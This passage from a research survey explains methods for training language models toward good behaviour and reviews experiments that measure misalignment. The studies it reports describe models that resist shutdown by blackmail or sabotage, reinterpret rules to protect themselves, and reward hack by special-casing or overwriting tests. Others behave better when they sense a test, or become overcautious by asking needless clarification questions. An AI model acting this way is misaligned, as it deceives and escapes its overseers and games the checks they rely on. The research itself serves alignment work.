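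Unstated suspicion or less revealing reasoning traces might explain the result. OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly from the reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its pretraining data and RL grading, so the comparison can't show how much the written principles contributed.

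In Apollo's own tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

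## Training on the reasons behind good behaviour

Deliberative alignment relies on written rules, but nobody can write a rule for every situation an agent might meet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried teaching them why some actions are better than others, hoping that the reasons carry over to situations the training examples don't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that this worked much better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reasons and how much from better responses in general.

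The work began after Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* found that models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when placed in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the later research.

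Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came from a gap in Claude's training rather than from training that rewarded it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it apparently relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

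### Correct refusals are not enough

The main experiments used three honeypots, test scenarios that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action in 22% of runs on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so its pretraining data couldn't have included a description of the test.

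The researchers first trained on Claude-generated scenarios much like the honeypots. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI resisted the temptation. Finetuning on these transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses in RL worked even worse.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before the user's message, and removed the instruction before training. This is context distillation again. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act transparently, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting refusals lowered the rate to about 3%. (Kutasov and colleagues also mention a variant in which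 good responses follow a ruthless instruction during training, a form of recontextualisation.)

The AI resists temptation in both datasets, so the difference must lie in how it does so. In a sample produced without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to ships decides not to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In a sample produced with the instruction, an AI that could alter performance data lists its obligations, identifies the change as falsification, and plans to document the unfair comparison and object through proper channels. The second response contains more ethical reasoning and also a better alternative to misbehaving, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two improvements.

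### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the dataset that worked best, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect at an electricity grid asks Claude how far to raise the limit for automated defensive responses. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to pick a number because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests speeding up approvals and automating only small, reversible measures.

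Kutasov and colleagues made the data in six steps:

1. Split Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by making the user sound more like a real person.
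5. Generate a response with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to Claude, and have it rewrite the response to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

The table shows the average misalignment rate on the three honeypots after training Claude Sonnet 4 on each dataset.

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned actions (%) |
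|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, refusals only | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, refusals written under the best instruction | 30 | 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 | 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | 1 |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2 |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19 |

Three million tokens of advice matched about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. Leaving the prompts unimproved made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite removed almost all of the benefit.

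That last result is surprising because the responses from step 5 already came from a model with an encouraging system prompt. On the test-like scenarios, a similar instruction was enough to reach 3% without any rewriting, perhaps because that dataset was about ten times as large and much closer to the test.

The advice data was also closer to the test than its format suggests. Before generating scenarios, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The resulting conversations contain no honeypots, but they target the same behaviour that the honeypots test. The experiment therefore shows that training on advice can change how a model acts, but not that advice on arbitrary ethical questions would have worked as well.

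### How a good score can hide a problem

Training on scenarios close to a test can stop the misbehaviour that the test detects without removing its cause. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

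The experimental models showed the same pattern. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated assessment in which an AI investigates a model's behaviour in many kinds of situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not substantially improve the results, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Judged only by the honeypots, the 85-million-token dataset and the advice would have seemed equally good.

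Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character, because the model was trained on similar scenarios.

The public version of the test has lost much of its value for other recent models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that none of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took the harmful action in blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios. It attributes this to the scenarios having been public long enough to influence training, and calls for harder, less public ones. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's original study, a model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. The before-and-after comparisons on Sonnet 4 avoid the publicity problem, but Sonnet 4 could still have suspected a test.

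### Explanations to the user and hidden reasoning

None of the chat datasets described so far used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the mode in which Claude writes a reasoning trace before its answer. The training therefore didn't teach the model what to write in a hidden trace. When Kutasov and colleagues write about "reasoning" in these datasets, they mean the assistant's explanation to the user of a choice or a piece of advice.

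Training on difficult advice may still have affected how the model deliberates. Kutasov and colleagues print two samples of reasoning from the blackmail scenario. In the first, typical of models that choose blackmail, the AI calls it an ethical grey area but decides that its goal of serving American interests justifies using the affair. In the second, written after the training, the AI considers five options. It rejects blackmail as coercion, and rejects telling the engineer's superiors about the affair because the affair is irrelevant to the decision. It then notes that the company's leaders have approved the shutdown, and accepts it.

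The training data contained advice to humans, yet here the model applies similar considerations to its own survival. But this is a single sample, and Kutasov and colleagues don't say whether the model wrote it in a hidden trace or in its visible output. A better test would be to turn on extended thinking, collect traces from many scenarios before and after training, and count how often the reasoning and the action change together.

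If the effect does reach hidden traces, a developer could improve the reasoning without training directly on its text. That would help anyone who reads the traces to catch misbehaviour, because a model trained to produce good-looking traces might write them even when it goes on to misbehave.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The developer first has a language model write documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The developer then trains a base model to predict these documents token by token, and follows this with a smaller round of chat finetuning so that the model can hold a conversation.

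To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude invent about a hundred types of document, divide them into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. Another instance of Claude rewrote every document, and a final filter checked it against the constitution. Some documents were deliberately neutral or critical in tone.

Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chat. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, the models trained on it recalled fewer facts and invented more. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model mostly acquires knowledge from documents and learns from chat how to use it, so question-and-answer training on unfamiliar facts may teach the assistant to make things up.

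The documents also included about 12,000 fictional stories (30 million tokens) in which characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts and feelings, so they could give the reasons for an action without a chat transcript or a trace. Adding them to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though they were not about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

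Training on a large mixture of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens. Both percentages are for blackmail alone and for models built from a base model with generic chat finetuning, so they aren't comparable with the 22% average for Claude Sonnet 4.

Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap. After document training, the researchers' early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

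The Gemini work is the closest to a replication at another large company. Finetuning on chat data made with a similar pipeline improved results on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data in format or in the pressure they put on the model. Training on documents improved results on most of them, but the team spent many weeks getting it to work without damaging the model's other abilities.

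### One set of preferences, two lessons

Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) apply SDF between pretraining and alignment finetuning. The documents discuss and explain the reasons for a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave.

A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might also come to prefer affordable things or American things, or its preference might not extend beyond cheese. To demonstrate the idea, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then finetuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first came to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second came to favour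 pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a report on the research, the documents had to explicitly present the preference as a consequence of the value. It wasn't enough for the two to appear together.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got much less consistent results. They asked whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese examples or simply taught the value directly. Let $T_{df}$ be how strongly a model expresses the value, where $d$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and $f$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese examples. The quantity of interest is

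$$I=(T_{11}-T_{01})-(T_{10}-T_{00}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also sees the cheese examples, and the second is their effect on one that doesn't. If the documents only spread a general liking for American things, the brackets are equal and $I$ is zero. Of twelve combinations of model and value, six had a clearly positive $I$, one was borderline, and five showed no significant effect. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, and trained each model once, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

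The safety result has held up better. Li and colleagues wrote a spec explaining why a model should not act to preserve itself, partly with Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then tested two Qwen models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The table shows the percentage of runs with harmful actions.

| Model | Before alignment training | Finetuning with reasoning traces | Midtraining, then finetuning |
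|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The middle column is Li and colleagues' version of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5 model and found 6% with midtraining and 44% without it.

In both models, midtraining followed by finetuning without traces also did better than finetuning with traces alone. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's single sample that a developer can influence a model's reasoning without training on reasoning traces. With much more finetuning data, however, finetuning with traces alone caught up in Qwen3-32B, where both methods approached zero.

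Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations were better at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. One model, for example, argued that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations, and in Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because all three specs led to the same amount of training text, this is some of the best evidence that explaining the values behind rules helps in itself.

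### What later training leaves intact

Safety training is rarely the last stage of training, so its effects have to last through later stages. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic finetuning. The other three were trained on constitution documents and then on one of three datasets, which contained generic data, data about harmlessness, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start of RL stayed better aligned throughout.

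This was an easy test, because the RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

Baines and colleagues ran a harder test in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which requires them to consider qualifications and give priority to crews with fewer recent voyages. Others described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. In the finetuning examples, both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 finetuning examples (2%) to favour the cheaper crew, the model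 followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The Qwen models were also vulnerable to conflicting examples. When 2% of the finetuning responses went against the spec, the misalignment rate of the midtrained Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31%. That was still well below the 65% without midtraining, but when 20% of the responses went against the spec, the midtrained model no longer had an advantage over the original model.

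RL weakened the charter's influence as well. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after RL without thinking. With thinking on, the model often used ideas from the charter in its trace to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. So a trace can contain the right principles while something else determines the choice.

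OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result for a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on as many about AIs behaving badly, then gave both the usual reasoning training but no safety training. The first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, and it blackmailed less. On tests with agents, both copies did about the same as one trained without the documents. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that their documents worked best in combination with examples of good behaviour, because OpenAI's copies never received such examples.

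Even harmless training can weaken what a model has learned. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models on the original model's answers to ordinary requests. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its safety improvement and the midtrained model had lost 39%, though they ran this experiment only once. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of training on documents about a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

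Mixing the two kinds of data may work better. When de la Fuente and Conmy included the model's own answers to ordinary requests from the start of alignment finetuning, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on graduate-level science questions and stayed safe. When they added such answers after finetuning, accuracy recovered but the safety improvement faded. Answers from a Claude model didn't restore accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy text preserves abilities.

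### Tools the model never needs

If Claude's safety training failed partly because it consisted almost entirely of chat, training on a wider range of situations should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with RL on the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4. The original tasks covered many topics, but in most, a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, with little or no system prompt.

The researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tasks still looked little like the honeypots, because the tools were never useful and a human user was always present. But adding these tasks to the training mix made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots.

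The model had probably learned to be careful in plain chat and less careful wherever tools were available. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed. But a developer can easily add unused tools without building a working environment for an agent.

Training examples that lack variety can also teach a model the wrong lesson. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked what 1 + 1 is. Before training on a dataset, the team now has a language model search it for patterns that occur too often.

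### Reasons or better responses

The rewriting step that made difficult advice effective can change the reasons, the tone, the level of detail and the advice itself. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the benefit to ethical reasoning, but a general improvement in quality could also explain it. Google DeepMind likewise considers critique and rewriting the most important stage, and recommends saving the best model for it. Neither team compared equally good responses that gave the same advice with and without the reasons.

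De la Fuente and Conmy tried to isolate the effect of reasons in a much simpler case. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed answers to other questions. With examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of them. When each response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question was one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and nobody has explained why. Without this control, the whole increase would have been attributed to the stated reason.

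They also trained models to care about animal welfare. One dataset gave welfare as the reason for its advice, while another kept the advice but replaced most of the welfare reasons with practical ones. A judge scored how much concern for animals each response expressed, and the first dataset produced higher scores. But a model could score higher just by repeating the kind of reason it had trained on, so testing how the models act would be more informative than scoring their responses.

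In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) controlled for quality more carefully. Claude Opus 5 wrote two sets of advice conversations and stories through nearly identical pipelines, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. The researchers trained small sets of added parameters on each, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their main model, the handbook data made jailbreaks more likely to succeed and the constitution data made them less likely to, although neither contained a harmful request. Good writing can't explain this difference, so the values in the text must matter. But the constitution data contained both good conduct and the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

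Rewarding moral reasoning doesn't necessarily work better than rewarding moral actions either. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares the two in RL, using agents attacked with prompts that give them a different persona. In the 27-billion-parameter model, both rewards made the agent more robust, to about the same level. Attacks framed as fiction still succeeded.

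## Changing the prompt between generating and training on the reasoning

A model finetuned on its own responses learns to give them to whatever prompt the training example contains. If that prompt differs from the one used to generate the response, the model can pick up a habit that checking the final answers would miss. Context distillation uses this difference to teach good behaviour. For example, Anthropic removed ethical instructions from its data before training. Changing the prompt can also teach a model to cheat, even if every answer in the data is honest.

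### Honest answers that taught cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) demonstrated this with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short Python problems with test cases, one of which was always wrong. A correct program fails that test, so to pass every test the model has to write a special case for that input, which counts as a hack.

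The researchers generated responses under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones and had a judge model filter out the hacks. They then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. That left 146 examples, each with a reasoning trace and an honest program. They finetuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

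The finetuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest programs.

In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its trace, the model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, but decided to start with the correct logic. The program was correct, so it passed the filter. Because the system prompt was removed before training, the example taught the model to consider a workaround unprompted.

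Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of them was wrong. Most traces were less blatant than this example. Of ten traces picked at random, the researchers considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

A short calculation shows why filtering the answers isn't enough. Let $g$ be the prompt used to generate responses, $t$ the prompt used in training, and $A$ the set of responses that pass the filter. SFT on the kept responses pulls the model's behaviour under $t$ towards the distribution $\pi(y\mid g,A)$. At the start of training, its divergence from that target is

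$$-\log \pi(A\mid g)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g,A)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid g)}{\pi(y\mid t)}\right].$$

If the two prompts match, the second term is zero and only the filter has an effect. On a problem where the model hacks 28% of the time, the first term is $-\log 0.72\approx 0.33$, and the model can reduce it only by hacking less. If the prompts differ, the second term grows with any text that $g$ makes more likely than $t$ does, such as a remark about working around a test. Training then makes such remarks more likely under $t$.

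The researchers also report that this training on honest programs led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacks, and later experiments showed that keeping such a prompt limits how much hacking a model learns.

### What carried the effect

The model might have learned to hack from the traces' discussion of tests, or through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from text with no apparent connection to it. Subliminal learning works mainly when both models have the same starting point, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when the prompt was removed for training than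 when it was kept, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. It may still have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

A reader of the study suggested that the filter had caused the increase in hacking by discarding problems where hacking comes naturally, which left traces that discuss hacking where it makes little sense. The researchers replied that sampling ten responses had let them keep many problems with high hack rates. They guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Training on the programs without their traces would be a more direct test, because any remaining increase in hacking could not come from the traces.

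Undetected hacks are unlikely to have caused the effect, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, where the model chose between a general program and a special-cased one. The evidence comes from one small dataset and one kind of task, but it supports filtering traces as well as answers, as OpenAI and Apollo did when they kept only attempts that were honest and also reasoned from the rules.

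### Reversing the contrast

Some of the same researchers reversed the effect with recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The table shows both directions for the smallest-number problem, with an invented trace in the right-hand column.

| Stage | Towards hacking | Recontextualisation |
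|---|---|---|
| Prompt for generating | Pass the tests, even by special-casing | Write a general solution and never hard-code |
| Trace | One test is wrong. I could work around it, but I'll start with the correct logic. | One test is wrong. The function should return the true minimum anyway. |
| Program | Returns the minimum | Returns the minimum |
| Prompt for training | No instruction about tests | Do anything to pass the tests |
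| Hacking afterwards | Rose | Fell |

The model learns to write the general program even when the prompt allows a hack. If the model hacks anyway and the grader rewards it, training associates the hack with a prompt that allowed it, which affects the model's behavior on ordinary requests less.

Azarbal and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-mini with a grader that rewarded passing three tests, the first of which was always wrong. Finetuning on the highest-scoring responses under a neutral prompt increased hacking. Generating responses under an instruction not to hack and training on them under one that allowed it worked best. In another experiment, users told the model how they would score its response, for example by counting keywords. Using the same prompt in both stages made the model game the score more, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation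 criteria worked better than naming the specific trick, so a developer may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

Their first result with RL is harder to interpret. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and a reward based on a lie detector that caught only 70% of lies. Recontextualisation reduced deception, but the researchers later found that irrelevant prompts worked about as well. Because the prompt changed between generation and training, the ratio of new to old token probabilities often fell outside GRPO's clipping limits. Many responses dropped out of the update as a result, so the model learned less regardless of what the prompts said. The researchers now recommend calculating the ratio differently.

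Recontextualisation also has drawbacks. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deceptive responses from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualisation reduced them only to 6.0%. Some models became slightly worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, every training prompt told the model to lie, but only a quarter of its early responses were deceptive, so the model may have learned to ignore instructions.

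Another possible problem is that a model that hacks after being told not to may fill its reasoning trace with excuses. Changing the prompt before training accounts for the hack but leaves the excuses in the training data. These experiments don't show how serious this is, because they used models that don't write long traces by default.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Developers use inoculation prompting when the training data already contains bad behaviour. They leave the responses unchanged but add an instruction requesting that behaviour to the training prompt, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

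Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In SFT, the push on the score of a target token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$. If the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.8 under the instruction, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.2. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

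Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a small Qwen model an invented association between a name and a writing style. A prompt that relied on the association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They finetuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test, using training prompts that asked for such code. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before finetuning, although it was finetuned only on hacks. It could still learn Python syntax and instruction following from the hacks.

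The method can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. A model finetuned to write insecure code, for example, may also give dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the model still learned to write insecure code but misbehaved much less in other ways.

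### Why the wording matters

An inoculation prompt has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error with a nearly identical placebo prompt that mentioned only writing code. The placebo did not prevent emergent misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also worked poorly.

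Small changes to a prompt's wording can matter even when the meaning seems the same. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution and the model agreed, which taught it to agree with wrong solutions too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

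They recommend testing prompts before training and choosing one that strongly brings out the behaviour. In four comparisons, the correlation between this strength and the prompt's later success as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But the test failed for Qwen-2-7B. None of the prompts made the model hack before training, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions, yet several worked well in training. The surprise explanation doesn't easily account for inoculation prompts that work without visibly eliciting the behaviour beforehand.

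Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the prompt means. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that using any fixed prompt throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so both wanted and unwanted traits weaken when the prompt is absent. Varying the wording during training restored the wanted traits but also brought back some of the unwanted ones. The placebo results show that the prompt's meaning still matters, but a low rate of bad behaviour may be partly due to the change of prompt between training and testing.

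### When the behaviour returns

If training ties a behaviour to a prompt, similar prompts may bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to answer as Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost zero in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers included the instruction at test time.

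Other prompts worked as triggers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of responses in some runs and none in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. A model inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told it was a truth-seeking AI, although the same prompt didn't have this effect on the original model. Someone who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to think of testing these prompts.

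Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict the triggers. They finetuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The high rate alone is unsurprising because that prompt openly requests malice, but less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

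For each test prompt, they recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and measured how similar these were to its average activations on the training prompts. They then compared the ranking of prompts by similarity with the ranking by misaligned answers. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Using similarity in the meaning of the text instead gave lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

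In a second test, where inoculation had suppressed capital letters, activation similarity gave correlations of about 0.9, while text similarity had no predictive value. A developer could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test first. The correlations don't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing the effect.

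### Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from SFT on answers alone, so it may not apply to reasoning models. The table shows what each study trained on.

| Study | Training | Reasoning traces in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | SFT | Yes |
| Wichers and colleagues | SFT | No |
| Tan and colleagues | SFT | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | SFT | No |
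| Dubiński and colleagues | SFT | In one set of experiments |
| Anthropic's production experiments | RL | Yes |

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, comparing training with and without reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B wrote the responses, and the researchers included an inoculation prompt during training. They then asked the finetuned models unrelated questions, using the same prompt and with thinking turned off.

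| Training text | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers written without thinking | 18.4 |
| Answers written after thinking, trace removed | 6.3 |
| Answers written after thinking, trace included | 3.1 |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the trace strengthens the inoculation by giving a reason for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. But most of the improvement remained after they removed the traces. They suggest that the empty thinking tags may have helped. The answers may also differ when a model has thought first, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

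On-policy data also helped. With the inoculation prompt back in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar comparison, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic's experiments combined reasoning traces with on-policy RL. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation led to a 75% to 90% reduction in the emergent misalignment that followed from reward hacking. Anthropic measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't rule out that some prompts could still trigger misalignment. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

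Preventing the hacking itself is harder. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade it. Without any intervention, the model learned to hack on about 79% of problems. With inoculation, it hacked little by the end of some runs but learned to hack almost completely in others. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most. These runs had thinking turned off.

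*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar result for another set of coding tasks. After RL with inoculation, hack rates ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% depending on the test prompt, with margins of error of 10 to 17 points. After ordinary RL, the hack rate was 49.8% under the prompt used in that training. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. In RL, a prompt that permits hacking may also lead the model to try it more often, which gives the grader more hacks to reward.

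A related method is to describe the flawed grader in the prompt instead of requesting bad behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with users' sums, even wrong ones, and stated in each prompt how easily the grader was swayed. When they later described a strict grader, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. Three of the nine runs did not improve.

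### Adding clean examples

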